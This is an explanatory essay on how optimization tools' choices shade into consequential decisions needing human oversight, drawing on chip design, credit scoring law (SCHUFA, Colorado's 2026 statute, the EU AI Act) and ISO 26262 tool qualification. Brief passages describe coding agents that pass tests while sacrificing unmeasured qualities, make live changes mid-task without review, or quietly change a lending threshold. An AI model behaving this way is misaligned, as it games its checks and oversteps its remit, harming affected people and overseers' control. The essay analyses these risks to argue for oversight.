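# When a design tool's choices become decisions that need human oversight

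## What separates optimizing from deciding

Optimization means searching a set of options for the one that scores best on a stated measure, within stated limits. Engineers, film studios, trading firms and programmers hand much of this search to software because there are too many options to go through by hand. Most of the work is calculation, in which someone has said what counts as better and the software finds it. But the same software can also settle how much speed a chip should give up to save power, or how much risk a firm should run to trade quickly. People usually expect a person to answer for choices like these. Here, a consequential decision is a choice that settles an open question and materially affects people, money or safety.

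### The parts of an optimization problem

Every optimization problem has a decision variable, which is whatever the software may change, and an objective, which is the measure the software tries to maximize or minimize. There are usually also constraints, the limits that every acceptable solution must respect. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) find a value judgement in each of these parts. Their simplest example is car safety. A company that made safety its only objective would build a car that never left its parking space, so in practice carmakers treat safety more like a constraint on other goals.

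A design can depend heavily on whether a value is treated as an objective or a constraint. A constraint rules out options but doesn't affect the choice among those that remain. If a city requires a housing developer to include a minimum number of rent-stabilized flats, and the developer maximizes profit, the best-scoring plan will tend to contain exactly the minimum. If the developer instead maximized the number of these flats within a budget, the same two concerns would produce a different building.

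Where several goods belong in the objective together, someone has to say how they exchange. A trade-off weight is the number that says how much of one good is worth giving up for another. The usual recipe multiplies each measure by its weight and adds up the results. Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *ORFS-agent*, use this form for an AI agent that tunes chip-design software:

F = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₙfₙ

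Each f is a property of the finished layout, such as the total length of its wiring, and each α is a weight of zero or more. The user states in plain language which properties to favour or limit.

The search is mostly trial and error guided by earlier results. In one scenario that Ghose and colleagues describe, the agent launches 25 runs of the design software at once, each with different settings, and stops them after 30 minutes. It collects the measurements (using early estimates for runs that did not finish), looks for patterns, proposes new settings and starts again. Across six test cases, the agent beat a standard tuning program by up to 2.7% while using 40% fewer rounds. To run this loop, the agent needs only the weights for goals such as short wires and a fast clock, and does not have to decide which goal matters more.

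### Two layouts and one weight

Suppose the search has come down to two chip layouts. Layout A runs at 1.50 gigahertz (GHz) and draws 1.00 watt. Layout B runs at 1.40 GHz and draws 0.80 watt. The score is speed minus w times power, where w is the trade-off weight:

- A scores 1.50 − 1.00w
- B scores 1.40 − 0.80w

The scores are equal when 0.10 = 0.20w, or w = 0.5. At w = 0.3, layout A scores higher, 1.20 to 1.16. At w = 0.8, layout B scores higher, 0.76 to 0.70. The weight w is the amount of speed, in gigahertz, that the buyer would give up to save one watt. Layout B is 0.10 GHz slower than A and uses 0.20 watt less, so it is the better choice for anyone who would give up more than half a gigahertz per watt saved.

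A layout C might run at 1.35 GHz and draw 1.05 watts. It is slower than A and uses more power, so no weight of zero or more will select it, and software can discard it without any information about the product. Neither A nor B beats the other on both speed and power, and engineers call the set of such unbeaten options the Pareto front. Software can find the front by computation, often a great deal of it, but choosing a point on it requires a judgment about what the chip is for, such as a desktop machine plugged into the wall or a sensor that has to last a year on one battery.

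If an engineer sets w to 0.8 because the product is a sensor, the tool only calculates, and it would be strange to say that it decided on B. If the tool picks w itself, the arithmetic afterwards is the same, but the tool has decided what the product is for.

Settings other than the weight can also decide between A and B. With a power limit of 0.90 watt, the tool selects B whatever the value of w. It also selects B if the objective is changed to speed per watt, which uses no weight and gives B a score of 1.75 and A a score of 1.50. To find out who made the choice, an engineer has to look at the limits and the formula as well as the numbers in the formula.

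A weight fixed in advance also does not always capture what the person who set it wanted. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023), a case study of these methods, warns that even carefully chosen weights may lead to an unacceptable solution, so that the user has to change them and solve again. It also describes varying the weights systematically to see which options result. A tool that runs w from 0 to 1 and reports "A below 0.5, B above" leaves the choice to the engineer and shows how the result depends on the weight.

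*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), an economics paper, draws a similar distinction between prediction, which estimates the state of the world, and judgment, which works out what each outcome is worth. Its example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment that may be fraudulent. Suppose the software estimates a 20% chance of fraud. If a fraud costs the bank $200 and turning away an honest customer costs it $20, the bank should refuse any payment with a chance of fraud above about 9%, including this one. If turning away an honest customer costs $100 instead, the threshold rises to 33% and the bank should approve the payment, even though the estimated chance of fraud is still 20%.

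Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could do the judging, which no longer accurately describes what software does. In *Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent for the late stages of chip design that reads the latest reports and chooses whether to work next on timing, power or area, following a preference the user writes in ordinary language. In their main experiments, timing came before power and area, since a chip whose signals arrive late may not work at all. Choosing the order of work is arguably still execution. But "power and area second" does not specify how much area a milliwatt is worth, so when one finished design uses less power and another uses less area, something other than the user's stated preference has to determine the choice.

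### What happens to a choice nobody specifies

If the instructions leave out something valuable, the software usually treats it as worth nothing. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in optimization models that AI systems write, gives an example from workforce planning. The full objective adds up the costs of hiring, firing and wages. If any of these terms is missing, the model treats that item as free. A model without a firing cost will therefore produce plans that dismiss and rehire people whenever that saves a little on wages.

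With the two layouts, forgetting to include power is the same as setting w to zero, so A scores higher. A real search considers more than two candidates, and it will keep accepting layouts that are even slightly faster, no matter how much more power they use, until it hits a constraint.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person cares about several goods that compete for limited resources, and a machine receives an objective that includes only some of them. If the machine's search settles, every omitted good ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources for a good that counts, and score higher, so the search would not have finished.

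The paper illustrates the model with a content-recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. None of the four quantities can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement, the best score puts about 7.07 on each of those and nothing on the other two, for a total of 14.1.

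Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the minimum may be tolerable, so the theorem does not show that every omission is disastrous. They need further conditions to show that the loss can grow without bound. The more modest lesson for ordinary engineering is that leaving something out of a specification has the same effect as an instruction to sacrifice it, and a strong optimizer will sacrifice more of it than a weak one.

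It is also impossible to tell from the finished model whether an omission was deliberate. Laufer and colleagues describe a shirt company that minimizes the cost of its cloth and ends up with a factory that has dangerous working conditions. Leaving those conditions out of the formula was deliberate if the analyst knew about them and careless if not. The formula is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence about the people involved.

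### Where each field commits itself

A poor choice is more serious once it has reached the factory than while someone can still easily reverse it. The commitment point is the step after which undoing a choice is costly or impossible. Sign-off is recorded approval, by a person or a set of checks, before work passes that point.

Chip designers use software called electronic design automation (EDA). *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes the design sequence. The company sets its goals for power, performance and area at the planning stage. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware language, and the tools turn that description into logic gates, place the gates on the chip and wire them together. After final checks, the company sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Before tape-out, switching to a different w takes some computing time.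 Afterwards, a change can require a new set of masks (the stencils for printing the circuit), which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip, and another three to four months of manufacturing. Most teams need at least one correction. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents reported a chip that succeeded at the first attempt, down from 14.4% in 2024. Those corrections repair faults, but a chip with the wrong trade-off may pass every check because nothing in it is broken.

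Computer-generated imagery uses software to simulate light, water, cloth and crowds and to work out the colour of every pixel. Much of the optimizing concerns computing time, such as how many rays of light to trace before the grain in the image is low enough. Generative tools can also fill in a background, a face or a whole shot from a short description, which leaves many choices to the tool. Artists can redo a shot as often as the budget and schedule allow, so the commitment point comes late, when the studio delivers the finished picture for release. The studio can replace the file afterwards, but people will already have seen the first version.

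A trading program decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantities. A fund that wants to sell a million shares faces a trade-off much like the one between the two layouts. Selling fast pushes the price down, but selling slowly leaves the fund exposed if the price falls on its own. The weight given to that risk determines how fast the program sells. The commitment point is execution, when the exchange matches the order with someone else's. The firm can cancel an order until then, but afterwards it can generally only trade back at the new price. A fast program may execute thousands of orders before anyone checks them.

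In programming, AI agents write code, test it and revise it until the tests pass. Because the agent is optimizing for passing the tests, it may sacrifice qualities they don't measure, such as security, running costs or how easily a colleague can read the code. Programmers keep old versions of their code, so an edit is easy to reverse. A change becomes a commitment when the code goes live for customers, or when a command acts directly on a running system or its data. An agent with permission to run such commands can make that commitment in the middle of a task, with no release to prompt a human review.

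### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person is in the loop when they approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop sets limits in advance, watches the system act within them and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves the action or watches in time to prevent it. An engineer in the loop sees both layouts and picks one. An engineer on the loop might allow the tool any w between 0.6 and 0.9 and follow its progress. B wins throughout that range, so the engineer has in effect already chosen B. If the range is widened to 0.4 to 0.9, the tool makes the choice, although the engineer's role is formally the same.

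Chip designers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" a little differently. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) says that older tools need a human in the loop mainly to carry work between disconnected programs, and that AI agents move the engineer to a supervisory role on the loop. Its scale of autonomy starts at level 0, where the engineer drives the tools. At level 2 the engineer reviews suggestions and accepts or rejects them, and at level 4 the engineer is an architect who defines the intent. At level 5, which the paper treats as a future system, the engineer observes and never intervenes.

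A scale like that measures how much the person does, not who sets the terms. Altavilla and Blanco (2020), in *Are AI tools going to be the new designers?*, separate the two. They call defining the task's objectives "direction" and doing the work "execution". At the fourth of their five levels, the computer directs and the human executes. The designer still selects the final design, but the tool has set the limits of what is acceptable. The designer is in the loop by any ordinary account, but may have decided very little. Approval can also mean little because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

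Even with a person somewhere in the process, an organization still has to work out which of the system's choices count as decisions, how much review each decision needs before the commitment point, and who is accountable for the result. This applies to designing a chip as much as to making a trade or writing a line of code.

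## The legal tests: the SCHUFA judgment and Colorado's 2026 law

Judges and legislators have already had to say when a calculation counts as a decision, mostly because of software that assesses people. The leading European case concerns a woman in Germany, identified in court papers as OQ, who was refused a loan.

### The SCHUFA case

A lender turned OQ down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies credit scores. SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as their group has. OQ asked the company what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. Nathan Genicot recounts in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that SCHUFA told OQ her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It refused to disclose the factors in the calculation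 or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

This defence fits the distinction Agrawal and colleagues drew between prediction and judgment. SCHUFA estimated the probability that a customer would repay. The bank chose the minimum probability at which it would lend, and therefore how many reliable customers it was willing to turn away to avoid one who would default.

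The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already an automated decision. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that it was.

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on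 the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU held that the word is broad enough to include a calculated probability, partly because the law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automation was easy to establish because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.

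The remaining question was the score's effect on OQ. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. The bank therefore "draws strongly" on the score. Because the score played a determining role in whether people got credit, the CJEU held that producing it was itself a decision.

So the ruling depends on how banks behave, and SCHUFA's own description of its role did not change the outcome. The CJEU also looked for automation in the scoring, not in the lending. It seems to follow that a bank could not take the score outside Article 22 by having a clerk sign every refusal if the clerk nearly always followed the score.

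### The gap in protection

The CJEU's second reason concerned who could explain the refusal. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but generally could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by dividing the work between two firms.

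This is a good argument for making SCHUFA explain its scores, but a weaker one for calling a score a decision. A legislature could require explanations of credit scores without settling what a decision is. Genicot points out that the United States already does something similar through the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered them, whatever anyone later does with the scores.

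Genicot mainly objects that a score's legal status now depends on how the buyer uses it. The same 85.96% is a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, and perhaps not if another bank treats it as one factor among several. The agency has to tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, but it may not know then how a bank, employer or insurer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. That would be easier to apply, but a score that nobody acted on would then count the same as one that lost someone a home.

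One could also object that SCHUFA should not answer for the effect of a cut-off that the bank chose. OQ would have passed with a cut-off of 80% and failed with one of 90% on the same score. But the ruling leaves room for the bank's refusal to be a decision as well, and SCHUFA also made choices of its own. The factors and weights that it refused to disclose determined whether OQ scored 85.96% or, say, 91%. Even a prediction can therefore contain choices that matter to the person it describes, and the bank could neither see nor change the ones SCHUFA made.

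### What courts and lawmakers did next

The CJEU did not decide OQ's own dispute. A German provision that allows businesses to use credit scores under certain conditions might have counted as a law authorising automated decisions. The Wiesbaden court doubted this, because the provision regulates the use of a score and not its production. The CJEU sent that question back to the Wiesbaden court. According to the CJEU's press release, its rulings also bind other national courts that face a similar issue. Lölfing and Boardman, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, drew the broader lesson in the title of their article, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

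In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in another credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Steptoe expected the package to significantly change the EU's approach to automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

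The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted. By March 2026 they appeared to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22 from their draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the draft kept the prohibition. But the draft clarified the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This may matter a good deal in practice, because a lender that could employ loan officers would find it easier to argue that it needs software to make the decision.

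The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's report on that position, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the April wording survived. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two sides agree, the Article 22 that the CJEU interpreted in 2023 remains the law.

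### Colorado's definition of influence

Colorado instead wrote its tests into a statute. Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that required companies to assess and manage the risks of "high-risk" AI systems. The new law mostly requires them to tell people when software has influenced a decision, and to reconsider some of the results.

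The law covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Its definition of a "consequential decision" is narrower than the one used here so far. The decision must be about a consumer, a term that includes employees and job applicants, and must concern one of seven areas:

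- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

Unfavourable prices and terms count too, if they are likely to limit someone's access substantially.

The software must also "materially influence" the decision, which means that its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. The law lists ways of affecting an outcome, including constraining, ranking, scoring and recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

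Colorado's test is easier to meet than the one in the SCHUFA judgment. Suppose a lender awards up to 70 points for income and job history and up to 30 for an outside credit score, and lends to anyone with at least 60. Whatever their credit score, applicants with 60 or more points for income and job history get the loan, and those with fewer than 30 are refused. The score matters only for applicants in between, and for them it is clearly a material influence in Colorado's sense. But if most applicants fall outside that range, the lender will not refuse almost everyone with a low score, and it is doubtful that it "draws strongly" on the score.

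The word "constraining" matters because software can determine an outcome by removing options before a person sees them. If a hiring program cuts 200 applications to 10, the recruiter may choose freely among the 10, but the program has already rejected the other 190. A power limit can rule out chip layouts in the same way.

The definition still leaves some hard cases. A manager might read a program's recommendation, study the file and reach the same conclusion they would have reached without it. The recommendation did not change the result, but it may have changed "how a consequential decision is made", which the law also mentions. The attorney general may issue rules that clarify the point with presumptions and worked examples.

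### What Colorado leaves out

Colorado's law exempts ordinary tools such as calculators, databases and spell-checkers. A spreadsheet is exempt if it needs human analysis and uses no machine learning. The law also exempts low-stakes and routine work such as scheduling, along with advertising, search and content moderation.

Narrow procedural tasks are exempt if they neither produce a prediction or inference about a consumer nor materially influence a consequential decision. Checking that an application form has a signature would presumably qualify, but predicting from the same form whether the applicant will repay would not.

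Software that only summarizes, organizes or presents information for a human reviewer is exempt too, provided it does not produce a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the result. This may be the weakest of the exclusions. A program that shortens a ten-page loan application to one paragraph might leave out the applicant's explanation for three missed payments. The loan officer would then decide without that explanation, even though the program had not ranked or recommended anything.

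Colorado's law exempts fraud prevention regardless of its effect. If a bank refuses a card payment as possible fraud, an honest customer could be stranded at a petrol station and would probably have no right under the law to an explanation or a review. Some of the exclusions therefore reflect a policy judgment that certain activities should be free of these duties, even when their effects are important.

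### Human review after the fact

A consumer who receives an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review". The company must choose a reviewer who is trained for the task and has the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must look at the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. The company does not have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

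This demanding definition rules out a reviewer who sees only a score and a "confirm" button. But the review happens after the decision. The company can refuse a loan automatically with nobody in the loop, and it has to involve a person only if the applicant asks, and then only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Article 22 is stricter on this point because it prohibits automation by default and allows it only as an exception.

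Colorado's law also deals with the gap that worried the CJEU, without having to call a score a decision. The software's developer must give the company that uses it a description of the training data, the known limitations, instructions for human review and the information needed for consumer notices. The company must then explain an adverse outcome in plain language within 30 days, including the part the software played. Under these rules, a lender could not simply have referred OQ to the scoring company. She could have corrected factual errors in her data but would have had no right to have the score itself corrected. If either firm withheld information as a trade secret, she might still not have learned the weights.

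Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and he must adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Enforcement may be delayed by a federal lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company xAI brought against the earlier law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the court ordered the attorney general not to enforce that law or its replacement for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. When the firm wrote in May 2026, xAI had signalled that it would file a new request against the replacement, due no later than 11 June.

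### The European AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses similar language for a different purpose. It places duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for certain uses in listed areas such as employment, education and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do at least one of the following:

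- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a task that prepares for an assessment

The last exemption would not cover SCHUFA's scoring, even though a credit score prepares for a bank's assessment. Under an exception at the end of Article 6(3), a system in a listed area is always high-risk if it profiles people, and SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The exemption is therefore more useful for a program that sorts incoming documents than for one that estimates how their authors will behave.

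The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission missed the 2 February 2026 deadline. The high-risk duties will also apply later than planned. Parliament and the Council agreed on a new timetable in May 2026, as reported in SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

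### A layout, a crowd, a trade and a code change

None of these laws would normally apply to the choice between chip layouts A and B. The tool processes no personal data and makes no decision about an identifiable person. The choice may affect many people once the chip is in their phones or cars, but it affects them as users of a product.

A rendered crowd is usually outside these laws as well. If the software invents a thousand spectators and places them in a stadium, nobody gains or loses a job or a service. Scans of real performers would involve personal data, so other parts of the GDPR would apply, but placing a digital figure in the stands would still not affect the performer's access to anything. But if the studio used software to rank extras and hired those at the top, that would be an employment decision, and Colorado's law would probably cover it.

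Colorado's law covers decisions about a consumer's access to the services on its list, which includes any "financial or lending service." A fund's program that sells a million shares may lose its investors money without making a decision about any one of them. A broker's software that refused to open an account for a particular customer would be a much clearer case.

Most code changes have nothing to do with an individual either. The exception is a change to software that makes decisions about people. Suppose a coding agent, while tidying up a lender's program, raises the minimum score from 80% to 90%. The program will then refuse every applicant who scores between the two. Colorado's law partly covers this. A developer that changes the parameters or default settings of a covered system in a way that is likely to materially affect its results must notify the companies that use the system.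 The developer and those companies must keep records for three years.

The AI Act's list of high-risk areas extends beyond decisions about individuals to critical infrastructure, where the concern is physical safety and the supply of essential services. An AI system used as a safety component in running an electricity network could therefore be high-risk even if it never handles a personal file. But an ordinary coding assistant would not become high-risk just because a power company's programmers used it.

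Most engineering choices fall outside these laws because the laws protect particular people in particular situations. But the CJEU's way of judging influence does not depend on personal data. The court looked at what banks did with the score, and an engineering firm can look at what its staff do with a tool's output. If an engineer accepts the top-ranked layout 98 times out of 100, the tool's ranking may be determining the choice, even if the approval form records it as the engineer's decision.

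The figure would not prove that, though. If the engineer set the trade-off weight and the tool applied it correctly, the engineer should agree with the tool nearly every time. The same figure is more worrying if the tool chose the weight, because then nobody may have considered the trade-off.

The problem of divided knowledge also applies to design tools. The vendor of a chip-design tool may know how it ranks layouts but nothing about the product, while the engineer who approves the layout knows the product but cannot see how the ranking works, so neither could fully explain the result alone. Like SCHUFA, the vendor cannot know in advance whether a customer will treat the ranking as advice or send the top result straight to the factory. The customer knows this and is therefore better placed to say how much depends on the tool.

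## How car-safety rules grade design tools: ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, gives carmakers a method for working out how far to rely on design software. Functional safety means protection from harm caused by malfunctioning electronics. The standard covers the chips and code that control functions such as braking and steering, as well as the software that engineers use to design them, because a bug in a design tool can cause a fault in the car. The rules for tools are in Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), in a clause headed "Confidence in the use of software tools".

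Before looking at any tool, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous work.

### Two questions about each tool

Engineers then assess the tool impact, which is whether a malfunction in the tool could put an error into the safety-related product or fail to reveal one already there. They choose TI1 if they can argue that neither could happen, and TI2 otherwise. A program that books meeting rooms is TI1. According to Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, the main electronic design automation tools are all TI2, including those that turn a circuit description into logic gates, simulate the circuit or place it on the chip.

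ISO 26262 also rates how confident engineers are that they would prevent or catch the tool's error. This tool error detection level is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. The safeguard may be inside the tool or anywhere else in the design process.

The two answers give a tool confidence level (TCL), as Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* sets out:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
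|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool rated TCL1 needs no further evidence. At TCL2 or TCL3, the company has to qualify the tool, which means documenting why people can trust it for this job. Because TI2 and TD3 cover "all other cases", a tool is rated TCL3 if nobody can make an argument for a lower level.

A tool confidence level (TCL) describes one use of a tool in one process, so the same product can be TCL1 at one company and TCL3 at another. The name misleads people. Siemens complains of vendors who advertise that a product has "achieved" TCL2, as if the level were a property of the product.

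### Four ways to qualify a tool

Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, describes the four methods in the standard:

- **Confidence from use:** the company shows that the tool has already done the same job under similar conditions.
- **Evaluation of the development process:** an assessor compares the way the vendor built the tool with a recognised standard.
- **Validation:** tests show that the errors engineers are worried about either do not occur or will come to light.
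- **Development to a safety standard:** the vendor built the tool itself under rules like those for safety-critical products.

The choice of qualification method depends on the tool confidence level (TCL) and the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) the tool will serve. Siemens validates the design tools it sells. It argues that an audited development process may not have been followed, whereas a test examines the tool directly.

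A company can also add checks until the tool no longer needs qualifying. In *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues tried this on a real automotive chain of 37 tools, using the standard's first edition. They listed 136 uses of the tools and the errors that could occur in each. Eleven tools needed qualification at the start, and only one did after the team added checks. Most of the added checks took little effort, such as having someone inspect a log to confirm that the compiler ran with the right settings. Avoiding qualification this way saves a lot of work, but a person who reads the same uneventful log every week may stop reading it closely.

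### Grading three tools

Suppose a team is designing a chip for a braking system. A logic synthesis tool turns the circuit description into gates. A separate program, called an equivalence checker, then compares the gates with the description and reports any input for which they would behave differently.

1. The synthesis tool could produce the wrong gates, so it is TI2.
2. The checker examines every version of the gates before the team uses them, so the team can argue for TD1.
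3. TI2 and TD1 give TCL1, and the synthesis tool needs no qualification.

The second step depends on which errors the checker can detect. It compares logical behaviour, not speed, so the team needs a separate timing analysis to catch gates that are logically correct but too slow. The two programs must also be independent. Slotosch and colleagues warn that tools from different suppliers may contain the same third-party component for reading source files. If both programs misread a line of the description in the same way, the comparison will pass despite the error.

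The team must also grade the checker. It could miss a fault, so it is TI2, and if the team has only medium confidence that later simulation would reveal the fault, the checker is TCL2. The team then has to qualify the checker instead of the synthesis tool. This is usually worthwhile, because comparing two circuits is a narrower task than designing one.

Without the checker, the synthesis tool is still TI2. If the team simulates the gates thoroughly, it might claim TD2, which gives TCL2. If it runs only a few simulations, the rating is TD3 and the tool is TCL3, even though its code is the same.

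The last example is a language model that writes both the circuit description and its tests. Suppose the requirement is to ignore a sensor after three consecutive bad readings. The model misses the word "consecutive" and writes a circuit that counts bad readings and never resets the count. Its test sends three bad readings in a row, and the circuit passes. In the car, three glitches spread over a year would make the circuit ignore a working sensor.

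1. The model could write a faulty circuit, and it could also write a test that misses the fault. Both uses are TI2.
2. The tests are the only check on the circuit, and they come from the same reading of the requirement. Without other evidence, this is TD3.
3. TI2 and TD3 give TCL3.

Running the equivalence checker afterwards would not help, because it would confirm that the gates match the faulty description. To improve the grade, the team needs tests or formal properties that someone has separately derived from the requirement. Adding a second language model helps less than it might seem to, because both models may make the same errors. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different providers.

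### Aviation's five levels

Aircraft makers use DO-330, a guide to tool qualification that accompanies DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software. The US aviation regulator recognises both as an acceptable way to show compliance, though not the only way, in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). DO-178C grades software from A, the most critical, to D. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on that grade and on what the tool does, as this table from Rapita Systems, a maker of verification tools, shows:

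| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the team relies on it to cut back other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest level, and the testing it requires approaches that for level A flight software. A tool that only checks for errors stays at TQL-5 however critical the aircraft system is, presumably because it can do harm only if someone has already made an error. ISO 26262 puts tools that could insert an error and tools that could miss one together under TI2.

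The middle row covers tools whose results let a team skip other checks. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors. A team that removes a filter because it trusts a tool depends more on that tool.

Slotosch and colleagues criticise the aviation levels for ignoring the chance that another step in the process would catch the tool's error. The table does ignore this, but a team uses the table only if it relies on a tool's output without verifying it. A full check of the output can therefore remove the need for qualification in aviation too. A partial check doesn't reduce the aviation requirements, but under ISO 26262 it can lower a tool from TCL3 to TCL2.

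A language model that writes level A flight code and its tests would get TQL-1 from the table for the code and probably TQL-5 for the tests. Neither grade accounts for the danger in the sensor example, which came from one model doing both jobs. The ISO 26262 method does account for it, provided the engineers rate TD honestly.

### Qualifying an AI tool

Even a company willing to qualify a language model directly would struggle to keep the qualification current. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive, and that language models change quickly. Conventional tools have the same problem to a lesser degree. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks code by mathematical proof, says each release that changes the program's capabilities may need requalification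 under DO-330.

According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a change to a tool matters under DO-330 only if it affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives. A compiler's developers can often show that an update does not change a particular function. It is hard to see how anyone could show this for a retrained language model, because any of its answers might have changed.

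Much of the recent work therefore leaves the model unqualified and builds checks around it. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) uses a language model to draft code and formal verification to accept or reject it. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, goes further and proposes a toolchain in which AI tools design the software architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. Every AI tool is classified, and traditional measures such as static analysis and code coverage check the results, so people rarely need to step in. Slotosch describes the proposal as largely theoretical, without practical experience behind it.

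Code coverage would be a poor safeguard in the sensor example. It measures which parts of the code the tests have run, so the faulty counter could still score 100%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that conventional checkers are independent of the language model but check only certain properties. A memory checker would not be affected by the model's misunderstanding of "consecutive", but it would not detect the resulting error either.

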